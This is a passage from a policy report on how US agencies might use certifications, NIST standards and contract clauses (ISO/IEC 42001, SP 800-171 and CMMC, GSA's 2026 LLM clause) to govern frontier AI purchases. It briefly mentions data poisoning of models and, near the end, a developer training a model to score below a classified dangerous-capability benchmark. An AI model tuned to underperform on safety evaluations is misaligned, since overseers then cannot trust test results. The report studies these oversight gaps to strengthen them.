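Companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification also choose and pay their auditors. Accreditation bodies oversee accredited firms, so these auditors have more supervision than those in Gujarat had under the old arrangement, and there is no evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors falsify results. But the Gujarat trial is a good reason not to assume that an auditor is independent just because it is from outside the company. An agency that relied heavily on certificates could copy the trial's treatment by choosing the certification body itself, paying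 it from a central fund and having a second team repeat some of the checks.

### The accusations against Delve

A scandal over security certificates in March 2026 illustrates a cruder danger, that a certificate may be issued without a proper audit. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, used AI to speed up the paperwork for security audits. It claimed over 1,000 customers in more than 50 countries, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company faked evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, and that audit firms then approved those conclusions without proper checks.

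The accusations concern ISO 27001, the information-security standard, and SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a company's controls. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports in which the auditors' conclusions had allegedly been filled in beforehand. It puts the price of some packages at $6,000 to $15,000, far below what established auditors charge.

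These are allegations, and they don't involve ISO/IEC 42001 or the firms that certified the frontier developers. If true, though, they show that a customer can receive a convincing document from an audit that hardly took place. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may be liable themselves. An agency can reduce the risk by confirming the certificate with the certification body and that body's accreditation with the accreditation body, which takes little time.

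### Could the certificate replace the whole review?

The strongest practical reason to accept a certificate is that most agencies could not review a developer's safety framework well themselves. A civilian agency that wants a chatbot probably has no specialists in biological weapons or model evaluation. If ten agencies buy from the same developer, ten weak reviews would cost more than one audit and might find less. An agency can also confirm a certificate in an afternoon, while a serious review could delay a purchase by months.

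Agencies would do well to share the work of reviewing frameworks, and they can do so without relying on an ISO audit. NIST's testing centre for advanced AI, or another body with the right experts, could review each developer's framework once and give the result to every agency. A certificate saves agencies work only on the questions its auditors examined, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require auditors to check whether a threshold is low enough to prevent a catastrophe.

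A certificate also offers some independence. Developers mostly judge their own compliance with their safety frameworks, while a certification body has to manage conflicts of interest and keep its auditors out of the certification decision. But the developer pays the certification body and can object to particular members of the audit team. The certification body has to show that commercial pressure doesn't affect its judgement, and the accreditation body checks this, but it can still lose a dissatisfied client to a competitor.

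International recognition is another advantage. According to BSI's record of the proposal for ISO/IEC 42006, common rules would make certificates comparable and prepare the way for countries to recognise each other's. A developer could then show the same certificate to American, British and Japanese buyers. However, DIN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006:2026* (2026) lists the European version as a draft, open for public comment until 24 September 2026. Wide recognition would reduce duplicated audits, but the certificate's finding would be just as limited.

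The main argument against replacing review with a certificate is that auditors judge the company partly against rules it wrote for itself. ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes the client's own processes and documents among the audit criteria. At the example contractor, the auditors would find a written threshold, a test result below it, a filter and a signed acceptance of the remaining risk. They could question whether the risk assessment was valid, but they have to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, and they would have no ISO limit to cite.

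A safety framework is useless if the developer ignores it when a release is late, and an officer who only reads the framework can't tell whether this happens. That is a good argument for an audit, but someone still has to read the framework to judge whether its thresholds are acceptable.

The agency could meet much of the objection by putting its own threshold in the contract, which would give auditors a limit that the company did not set. Auditors have to assess whether the management system can ensure that the company meets applicable contractual requirements, and ISO/IEC 42006 lets them compare controls beyond those in Annex A. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that such an audit is not a check of legal compliance, so the agency should not treat the certificate as proof that the contractor obeyed the contract.

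Auditors' lack of expertise is an easier problem to solve. An auditor with one year of AI experience could tell whether a required test took place but might not notice that it was far too easy. *What about ISO 42001*, from HITRUST, which sells a competing AI security certification, similarly criticizes the standard's limited depth on cybersecurity. HITRUST has an interest in saying so, but the text of ISO/IEC 42001 supports the criticism. A contract could require the certification body to hire excellent specialists, but they would still need a better standard for judging test results, such as NIST's appendix on uplift studies.

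The rules on reporting fit an agency's needs less well. If auditors find signs of an immediate and significant risk, the lead auditor tells the company and, if possible, the certification body. They may then change or end the audit. The auditors need the company's written consent to tell anyone else, unless the law requires disclosure. They could therefore learn of the example contractor's test results and have no right to warn the agency.

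Yearly audits are also infrequent for a field that moves as fast as frontier AI. Suppose the example contractor receives its certificate in March and gets the alarming results in May. The first surveillance audit might not take place until the following March. Until then, the contractor has to report changes that affect its ability to meet the standard, but a dangerous test result doesn't count as one if the contractor handles it through its management system in the usual way. The contractor could release the model and replace it with another before the auditors return.

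Replacing the agency's review entirely with a certificate would therefore serve the agency poorly, even if the auditors are honest and competent. The agency would give up its chance to judge the threshold, the tests and the safeguards, and would get only a finding about how the company is run. The developers' own statements don't support full replacement either. Anthropic presents its certificate as building on its existing safety work, including its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and not as a replacement for that policy.

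Certification of AI systems themselves might one day come closer to replacing review. ISO has a draft on how to design certification schemes for AI systems, ISO/IEC 42007, which is at the stage of comment by national members. The draft is a general framework, so somebody would still have to write a scheme with tests and limits for frontier models. For now, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry a statement that it does not authorise product labelling, and a company may not use it to imply that a model is certified.

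### Credit for governance alone

It makes more sense for the agency to accept the certificate only as evidence for the governance part of a safety framework, and to review the rest itself or have NIST's testing centre do so. The agency would save some work, and the most important questions would still be reviewed.

| Part of the review | How much the certificate can replace | What the agency still needs |
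|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible, and whether staff are competent | Most of it | The names of those who can stop a release, and their authority to do so |
| Records, internal audits and correction of failures | Most of it | Recent nonconformities and how the company corrected them |
| Staff reports of safety concerns | Some of it | Proof that the company protects people who report them |
| Whether the company follows its own framework | Some of it, if auditors examined decisions about frontier models | Records of decisions about the most capable models |
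| Thresholds, tests and safeguards | None of it | The full framework, test methods and results |

Even this limited credit should depend on the scope. A certificate for a cloud service is decent evidence of how a company manages that service, but weak evidence of how a separate research team decides whether to keep training a model. The agency could write:

> The contractor shall hold an accredited ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certificate whose scope includes the training, evaluation, internal use and release of every general-purpose AI model it develops. The agency may accept this certificate as evidence of the contractor's governance. The certificate is not evidence that the contractor's capability thresholds, evaluations or safeguards are adequate.

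The contract should also require the contractor to supply the statement of applicability and each audit report, and to promptly report any suspension, major nonconformity or reduction in scope. Because confidentiality rules restrict what the certification body can disclose, the contract should include the contractor's written consent for that body to answer the agency's questions and warn it of a serious risk. The agency could also ask for a specialist from NIST's testing centre to observe the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows regulators to observe if the certification body and the client agree beforehand, so the contract could secure the contractor's agreement.

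Some developers would object that the required scope extends far beyond the product on sale. That objection would be reasonable if the agency were buying a simple tool and had no concern about the company's other models. The agency would also have to justify the clause under the FAR's limits on restrictive requirements. If it couldn't, it could still accept a narrower certificate, but should then give credit only for the governance of the service that certificate covers.

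Under the broader clause, the example contractor would submit its certificate and skip most of the questions about job descriptions, training records and internal audits. It would still have to submit its framework, where the reviewer would find that the contractor allows a model to help untrained volunteers through nearly every step of making a weapon, provided none of them finishes. The agency could reject that threshold before signing, however well the contractor had done in its audit.

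## NIST SP 800-171 in defence contracts

NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-171 sets out how a company should protect sensitive government data on its own computers. It doesn't cover what an AI model can do, but its history is the best available evidence of what happens when an agency turns a NIST publication into a contractual duty. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has required contractors to follow SP 800-171 for about a decade.

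### How the clause makes the document binding

The data is called controlled unclassified information (CUI). A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict its handling, although it isn't secret. Engineering drawings for military equipment are a typical example.

The department's 2014 clause included a table of minimum controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue for federal systems (GovInfo, 2014). The department later replaced the table with a reference to SP 800-171, which NIST wrote for systems outside the government.

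The clause is number 252.204-7012 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the FAR. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) states that the contractor "shall implement" SP 800-171 no later than 31 December 2017, so it is hard to argue that the document is only guidance. Under a related provision in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a contractor that submits a bid thereby represents that it will implement the requirements.

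A contractor that thinks a requirement doesn't apply, or that has an equally effective alternative, must request a variance in writing, and the department's chief information officer (CIO) decides. Under the AI RMF and AI 800-1, the organisation makes that decision itself.

The department also added duties that citing NIST alone would not have imposed. The contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the department access for forensic analysis on request. It must also include the clause in subcontracts that involve the protected data. None of the three AI documents sets a deadline for reporting a dangerous test result, but an agency buying AI could similarly add one.

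The clause doesn't apply to contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). An AI clause with a similar exemption might not cover an ordinary chatbot subscription.

### 110 requirements and one score

SP 800-171 was suitable for this use because Revision 2 contains 110 separate requirements. NIST also publishes a companion guide with procedures for assessing them. The guide's latest edition, *Assessing CUI Security Requirements* (NIST, 2024), accompanies Revision 3. The department supplied a scoring method in its assessment methodology (DoD, 2020).

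A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't implemented, according to *DoD Assessment Methodology*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secureframe. The possible deductions total 313, so a company that had implemented nothing would score −203. Partial implementation earns credit in only a few cases. The training site Ancitus describes two: multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and encryption.

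Suppose an assessor finds five gaps at a small manufacturer:

| Finding | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Only remote users and administrators need a second proof of identity | 3 |
| The company encrypts its data, but with software that lacks federal validation | 3 |
| Nobody scans the systems for known flaws | 5 |
| Users can try an unlimited number of passwords | 1 |
| Visitors walk around without an escort | 1 |

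The company loses 13 points and scores 97. If it had no multi-factor authentication at all, it would lose two more and score 95.

Contractors enter their scores in a government database, along with the date by which they expect to reach 110. DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* specifies that they report only the total, so a score of 105 could mean one serious gap or five minor ones. A contracting officer would have to ask for more detail to know which. This problem would be worse for an AI safety score, because good marks for record-keeping could hide a failed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

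### Contractors' marks for themselves

For years, contractors mostly judged their own compliance. In 2019, more than a year after the deadline, the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements, according to GAO.

A contractor's self-assessment can be far from accurate. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025, the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act.

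The settlement shows how useful a precise standard is to the government, which could point to two numbers and the date the company learned the first was wrong. One settlement doesn't show how common such errors are.

Newer surveys also give reason for caution about self-assessment. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers August surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, and its headline summarises their findings. Both firms sell compliance products or services, so they benefit if contractors feel unprepared.

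### Adding outside assessors

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors were meeting the requirements. It simplified the programme in 2021, issued the main rule in October 2024 and began putting CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025. The full design has three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
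|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related CUI, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI tied to critical programmes or high-value assets | 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | The department's own assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

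CMMC's outside assessors, like ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, work for private firms hired by the company being assessed. But a CMMC assessor applies requirements that NIST wrote, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor judges a developer partly against the developer's own criteria. The government also checks CMMC assessment firms more directly. Before starting work, a firm must pass a Level 2 assessment by the department's team and be authorised by the Cyber AB, the programme's private accreditation body.

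By December 2025, the Cyber AB had authorised 92 firms, and the programme had 633 certified assessors. The department relies on about 200,000 companies, though many of them don't need an outside assessment. GAO criticised the department for having no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could waive the assessments, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

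Small firms complained mainly about the cost. The department's 2021 estimates for an assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports later Small Business Administration figures of about $593,800 per certification for a small business that needed an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that could assess itself. If the two groups are comparable, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor. Much of the cost probably comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, which contractors were already supposed to do.

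### The pause of July 2026

The programme's second phase was to make outside assessments a general condition of relevant new contracts from 10 November 2026. Level 3 was to follow in 2027 and full implementation in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the second and later phases. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports complaints from suppliers about costs and long waits for audits. Officials also cited a shortage of approved assessors, according to SecurityWeek (2026). GAO had warned of such a shortage in March.

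A memo of 3 September then directed contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from current solicitations and contracts. SP 800-171 itself remains binding. The Department of War's *About CMMC* states that Revision 2 is enforced through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) points out that a contractor that submits an inaccurate score still risks a False Claims Act suit.

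Kirsten Davies, the CIO who suspended the phase, said in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" and described compliance as a check at one point in time. That is a fair criticism of any periodic assessment, but it only weakly supports relying on self-assessment, which is also periodic and has a poor record here.

The department's reform task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes the head of a five-person company who faced costs of just under $200,000 for assessment preparation, the assessor's fee and fixing any problems. He said the task force had concluded that marking CUI more clearly would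 do most to reduce the number of companies facing such costs.

Many contractors have continued their CMMC work despite the Phase 2 pause. In a summer survey by Redspin, an assessment firm with an interest in the result, 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it from an outside assessor. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) also reports that only 10.6% of subcontractors said their prime contractors had paused CMMC requirements. Prime contractors can still require their suppliers to be assessed when the government doesn't.

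An assessment programme for frontier developers would avoid some of these difficulties. It would cover perhaps one or two dozen companies, and even a $600,000 bill would be trivial for most of them. But few people can judge whether a study of biological misuse was done well, so assessors could still be scarce. The agency would need to find qualified assessors before it made the assessment compulsory.

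### When NIST published a new edition

The standard text of the DFARS clause binds contractors to the version of SP 800-171 "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", unless the contracting officer authorises another. This caused little trouble while Revision 2 was current, but in spring 2024 NIST was about to publish Revision 3. Morrison Foerster's *A Sigh of Relief* explains that, under the clause, the new revision would have applied to every solicitation issued after its publication.

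The department issued Class Deviation 2024-O0013 on 2 May 2024, which fixed the clause to Revision 2, according to Crowell & Moring's *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024). A class deviation covers a whole group of contracts. This one took effect immediately and lasts until the department rescinds it, as Mondaq's *US DoD Issues Class Deviation Delaying DFARS Implementation* (2024) reports. NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May, according to Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements*.

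The department wanted to give industry time for a more deliberate transition, and it also had to adapt its own assessment system, which has been slow. The CMMC rule incorporates Revision 2 by reference, and eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* shows that the rule's scoring method depends on that edition. Officials told GAO that updating the training and examinations could take up to a year after new rules were final. In late 2026, defence contractors are still working to a text that NIST first issued in February 2020.

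Civilian agencies may move to Revision 3 before defence agencies do. A proposed FAR rule on CUI is heading towards that revision, according to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026). A company that serves both could therefore have to follow two editions.

An agency writing an AI clause would face the same choice with less time to make it, because six years is far too long to keep a fixed text on frontier models. The agency could fix the edition, schedule a yearly review, reserve the right to add urgent tests between reviews, and set a method for pricing the extra work.

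### Section 1513 and the security of AI models

The duty to apply SP 800-171 covers CUI, so it doesn't automatically protect a frontier model from theft. The definition of CUI excludes information that a company holds in its own systems and did not get from, or create for, an agency. This would normally exclude the weights of a model that a developer trained for the general market.

Congress addressed this gap in section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law. The section directs the department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the framework must address risks including data poisoning (in which attackers corrupt a model's training data), deliberate tampering with hardware or software, and accidental exposure of data.

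The framework covers the acquired AI and its components, including the weights, the source code, and the data and software used to develop it. The strictest protections apply to highly capable systems that would most attract attackers. The department must draw on established standards, including NIST's SP 800 series, and build the framework as an extension of existing programmes such as CMMC. It must then amend the DFARS to require contractors to follow the framework, after weighing the security benefits against the harm from slowing AI development.

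Section 1513 sets no deadline for putting the framework into effect. The department had to plan its own timetable and report to Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026. Less than a month later, it suspended much of CMMC, the programme meant to help enforce the framework. The department's description of CMMC after the suspension lists only the existing sets of 15 and 110 requirements, none of which is specific to AI. The suspension doesn't repeal section 1513, and the department can still write the framework into the DFARS. For now, though, contractors would mainly assess their own compliance with any new CMMC requirements.

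Even a complete Section 1513 framework would cover only part of what a frontier safety framework covers. Section 1513 is about protecting AI from attackers, and it doesn't require the department to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release. Protecting weights matters, but a paying customer could use a model to plan a biological attack without stealing the weights, poisoning the data or breaking into a computer.

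Section 1513 would do little about the example contractor, which sells to a civilian agency. If the company sold the same chatbot to the Defense Department, the section would cover the chatbot and the tools used to build it. The company's next model might benefit from better security if it were built with the same tools, but the department would not have acquired that model and would have no right under the section to see its test results.

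### What an assessor can mark as met

The difference between SP 800-171 and the AI RMF is clearest in the text of their individual provisions. Requirement 3.5.3 of SP 800-171 covers multi-factor authentication, and Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF covers safety evaluations:

| | SP 800-171, requirement 3.5.3 | AI RMF, Measure 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What it calls for | A second proof of identity for all administrator log-ins, and for other users' log-ins over a network | Regular safety evaluations, and a demonstration that the system is safe and its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance |
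| What an assessor can do | List the accounts, inspect the settings and try to log in | Read the evaluations and compare them with the organisation's tolerance |
| What proves a failure | One covered account that opens with only a password | A missing evaluation, or a risk above the organisation's own limit |
| What the organisation can change to pass | The log-in system | The AI system or the limit |

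Two competent assessors would almost always agree on whether a contractor meets requirement 3.5.3 of SP 800-171. They could also agree on whether a developer meets Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF, but a pass would mean something different for each developer.

Some requirements in SP 800-171 are less exact. Requirement 3.1.8 in Revision 2 requires companies to limit failed log-in attempts but gives no number, so a company could set the limit at a thousand. Revision 3 leaves a blank for an agency to fill in with the number, and the department published its values in April 2025. NIST could similarly improve the AI RMF by leaving a blank for risk tolerance that the buyer fills in.

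SP 800-171 also addresses an easier problem than an AI safety framework does. It requires companies to take particular precautions, and a company can meet all 110 requirements and still suffer a break-in. Security experts broadly agree that multifactor authentication helps, so NIST can require it without calculating how much risk remains. There is much less agreement about which test results show that a frontier model is safe.

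An agency can still write AI duties in this form if it specifies actions instead of asking for a safe model. For biological weapons, it could require that:

1. A laboratory approved by the agency completes an uplift study before the model's release.
2. The study includes a comparison group that works without the model.
3. The laboratory sends the full results to the agency.
4. The contractor doesn't release the model if the measured uplift exceeds the limit that the agency has set in the contract.

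An assessor could mark each of these as met or not met. The example contractor could no longer pass with a quiz or keep the results to itself, as long as the contract covered its unreleased model.

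## GSA's 2026 clause and proposals to require the AI RMF

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which agencies across the government buy ordinary goods and services, including software. In 2026 it issued a clause for AI purchases that cites NIST's AI RMF to identify which subcontractors have duties under the clause. The Defense Department's cybersecurity clause, by contrast, requires contractors to implement the NIST document it cites, SP 800-171.

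The clause is 552.239-7001 in the GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), the agency's additions to the FAR. GSA issued the final text on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause is a class deviation, so it remains GSA policy until the agency rescinds it or makes it a formal rule after public comment. The FAR rewrite discourages extra clauses in commercial purchases, but GSA has shown that an agency can still add AI terms through a class deviation.

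### Duties that follow the data

The clause covers large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. It applies if an LLM is a "material feature" of the government's purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). An agency's chatbot subscription meets both conditions. A contractor that drafts its own invoices with the same chatbot normally falls outside the clause.

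The government owns its data, and the contractor may not use it to train or improve models for other customers without express permission. The contractor must help the agency move the data to another supplier in open or standard formats. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the data, any model weights it fine-tuned for the government, and all backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* (MeriTalk) reports that contractors must also use American-run systems as far as possible and disclose whether they have modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements.

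The clause also sets deadlines for telling the government about changes and problems:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A planned material change, such as replacing the model | 30 days in advance |
| A provider's notice that it will retire a model | 5 business days after that notice |
| A material change that substantially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance | 7 days |
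| A material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor knows of it |
| An incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The seven-day notice comes closest to the concerns of a frontier safety framework, but it applies when a contractor weakens a model's safeguards. It does not cover test results showing that a model is more dangerous than previously thought, so a contractor that found its chatbot could help someone make a pathogen would not have to send the notice if it changed nothing.

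During the summer's consultation, FedScoop reports, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause largely takes this approach, which is sensible for protecting an agency's files but poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because a model's ability to help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on whether it has processed government data.

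### What changed after the March draft

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and initially gave the public two weeks to comment, according to Mondaq (2026). Industry objected to the draft's breadth. GSA released a revised version on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and held a listening session in July. It took comments until 3 August and received more than 75.

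The first draft is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It differs from the final clause in several ways:

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | A duty to maximise the use of American-run systems |
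| Supply chain | Every provider of an AI system used in the contract must follow the clause | Requirements pass to subcontractors that perform certain AI tasks and handle government data |
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles", with a ban on deliberately encoding ideological judgements | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspending use | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |

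The clause now covers fewer systems, but the government has more freedom to stop using a system that it does cover.

GSA also removed a sentence that could have forced contractors to switch off safeguards. Under the March draft, an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". A rule against answering questions about growing pathogens is usually such a policy, because the developer chose to adopt it. The draft also said contractors didn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so they could have kept refusals the developer had trained into the model, but probably not a separate filter like the example contractor's.

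All twelve company policies that METR reviewed include limits on the deployed model, so a developer could have breached the March clause by following its own safety policy. In June, GSA dropped the sentence that created this conflict, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. The final clause still overrides a contractor's commercial terms where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Putting a safety policy in the terms of service therefore doesn't fully protect it.

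### The AI RMF as a dictionary

The June draft defined four supply-chain roles, for companies that develop, operate, integrate or provide LLM systems. Each role had its own companion clause (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause relies instead on Appendix A of the AI RMF, which describes the tasks people perform during an AI system's life.

GSA uses four of the appendix's categories: design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring. A contractor must pass requirements down to a subcontractor that performs any of these tasks, to the extent that it "collects, processes, stores, retains, trains on, fine-tunes on, or otherwise handles Government Data".

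Suppose a reseller supplies a chatbot to an agency with help from three other companies. The first hosts the model and stores the agency's prompts. The requirements pass down to it because hosting is part of operation and the prompts are government data. They also pass down to the second, which fine-tunes the model on the agency's letters. The third trained the original model and gave the reseller a copy. Although training is a development task, the requirements don't pass down to this company because it has never seen the agency's data. It is the frontier developer and the only one of the three likely to have a frontier safety framework.

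Appendix A has a separate category for testing and evaluation, which is not among the four that GSA uses. A laboratory that only tested whether the model could help with biological weapons would therefore probably have no duties under the clause either.

GSA's clause uses four task descriptions from the AI RMF to define a group of companies. If GSA copied those descriptions into the clause and deleted the reference to NIST, nobody's duties would change. The Defense Department's clause, by contrast, relies on SP 800-171 for the list of precautions contractors have to take. A subcontractor in the group GSA defines could set no risk tolerance and run no safety evaluations and still meet the requirements that pass down to it because of Appendix A.

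An official who searches a contract for "NIST AI Risk Management Framework" and finds it can easily miss this distinction. A supplier bidding for another agency's work could cite its GSA contract as though the supplier had promised to manage risks under the framework. The second agency should ask what the supplier "shall" do under the framework and which subcategories it must carry out.

The March draft also used the AI RMF a little more like a benchmark, requiring contractors to supply, on request, system documentation "consistent with" the framework's guidelines. But they only had to supply existing commercial documentation, so well-organised records of an unsafe model could have satisfied the provision.

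### Certificates as evidence about subcontractors

Contractors must use their best efforts to check that subcontractors can handle government data properly. According to Legal 500, they can show this with a subcontractor's own attestation or with existing materials, such as audits, certificates and documents from FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would presumably count as evidence, but it would be weaker than a FedRAMP authorisation or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate because it covers AI management in general, while the contractor is checking data security. The prime contractor also remains responsible if a certified subcontractor mishandles the data.

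This is a reasonable use of certificates because it spares suppliers repeated audits without treating a certificate as proof that a model is safe. Accepting attestations is riskier because suppliers can overstate their compliance, as MORSECORP did with its cybersecurity score.

Private buyers may ask for more. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* (2026) advises companies to ask vendors for ISO/IEC 42001 audit evidence and a description of how their practices align with the AI RMF. It also recommends requesting attestations on how vendors assess frontier risks and on their procedures for withholding or restricting a model after evaluation. These attestations would give a buyer much more information about catastrophic risk than a data security certificate would.

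### Bills to require the AI RMF

In May 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Zach Nunn, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require federal agencies themselves to follow the AI RMF. Agencies would also work with NIST on further standards, and the bill would cover their purchases of AI systems and services. It excludes national security systems, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

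The proposal is several years old. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023, and Representatives Lieu, Nunn and Beyer backed a House version in January 2024. Neither became law. The 2026 bill went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, and most bills never leave committee.

A law like this would require each agency to set and document its own risk tolerance, which it could write into its contracts in place of the developer's. But most agencies would probably think first about their own use of AI. An agency that sends benefit letters might decide how many wrong letters it can tolerate and never consider whether its supplier's next model could help someone make a weapon. Two agencies could also set different limits for the same supplier.

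Lieu previously co-led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, whose 2024 report concluded that the NIST framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and so "is not a standards document". The task force recommended more voluntary guidance from NIST, including a risk profile for specific federal systems. The report's conclusion is consistent with the bill, which also calls for new standards, but it is a good reason not to expect much from a mandate to use the framework alone. Until more detailed standards exist, two agencies could both obey the law and do very different things.

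### OMB's memoranda and a classified benchmark

OMB memorandum M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI, and M-25-22 covers their purchases of it. Both direct agencies, so a contractor has duties under them only if the agency puts those duties into a contract. M-25-22 excludes some widely available products, such as word processors with AI features, if they have substantial purposes other than AI. A chatbot would not qualify.

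GSA's March draft took its definition of American AI from M-25-22. It also required contractors to supply information for agencies' impact assessments under M-25-21. The final clause's rules on moving data reflect M-25-22's policy against dependence on one supplier. None of these provisions depends on the AI RMF, AI 800-1 or ISO/IEC 42001, and none limits a model's dangerous capabilities.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, addresses dangerous capabilities, but only in cybersecurity. TechTarget explains that developers may ask the government to assess an unreleased model against a classified cyber benchmark. If the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A contract could make this voluntary process compulsory. The benchmark's secrecy makes it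 harder for a developer to train a model to score well below the threshold, but a vendor that couldn't read the benchmark would struggle to price the risk of failing or to dispute the result. An agency could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring the contractor to submit every new model and report the outcome, since both sides could tell whether the contractor had done so.

### The example contractor under the GSA clause

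The final GSA clause would apply if the civilian agency bought the example contractor's chatbot, because staff would type government data into the chatbot and the LLM is its main feature.

The contractor must guard against leaks and misuse of that data, foreign control, inaccurate answers and weakened guardrails. It has no specific duty to assess biological weapons or loss of control. The unreleased model is outside the clause anyway, because the agency isn't buying it and it has never processed the agency's data.

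The clause lets the government run automated assessments for "safety" and other factors of its choice, but it doesn't specify a result that would make even the chatbot unacceptable. In the March draft, these tests applied to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the government could keep its benchmarks secret. The agency could use such tests to ask the chatbot about pathogens, but it would be testing the wrong model.

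If the results alarm the agency, it can immediately suspend its own use of the chatbot. The contractor can keep training the next model and sell it to everyone else. It has to give the agency 30 days' notice only before replacing the chatbot's current model with the new one. The agency could then ask about the biological tests before the switch, though the public might already be using the model. The March draft would have let the government request existing commercial documentation about a system's risks. A published safety report would clearly qualify, but the contractor could argue that internal test results did not.

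The contractor reports its own violations and incidents, but the agency can test the chatbot independently. This improves on the AI RMF, which gives customers no right to test.

The cited edition is fairly clearly AI RMF 1.0, as Mondaq identifies it. Koses's *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), a memo from GSA's senior procurement executive, includes a rule that citations to statutes, executive orders and certain other government documents cover later amendments. The rule doesn't list NIST publications, so a revised AI RMF probably wouldn't change which subcontractors have duties.

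The GSA clause is easier to update. Contracting officers can add a new version to an existing contract if the contractor gets something of value in return. MeriTalk reports that GSA plans to use mass modifications to add the clause to its supply schedules, the standing contracts open to many agencies. If GSA ever wrote a threshold for dangerous capabilities, it could use the same method to add that threshold to many suppliers' contracts at once.

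## State and European laws that refer to these standards

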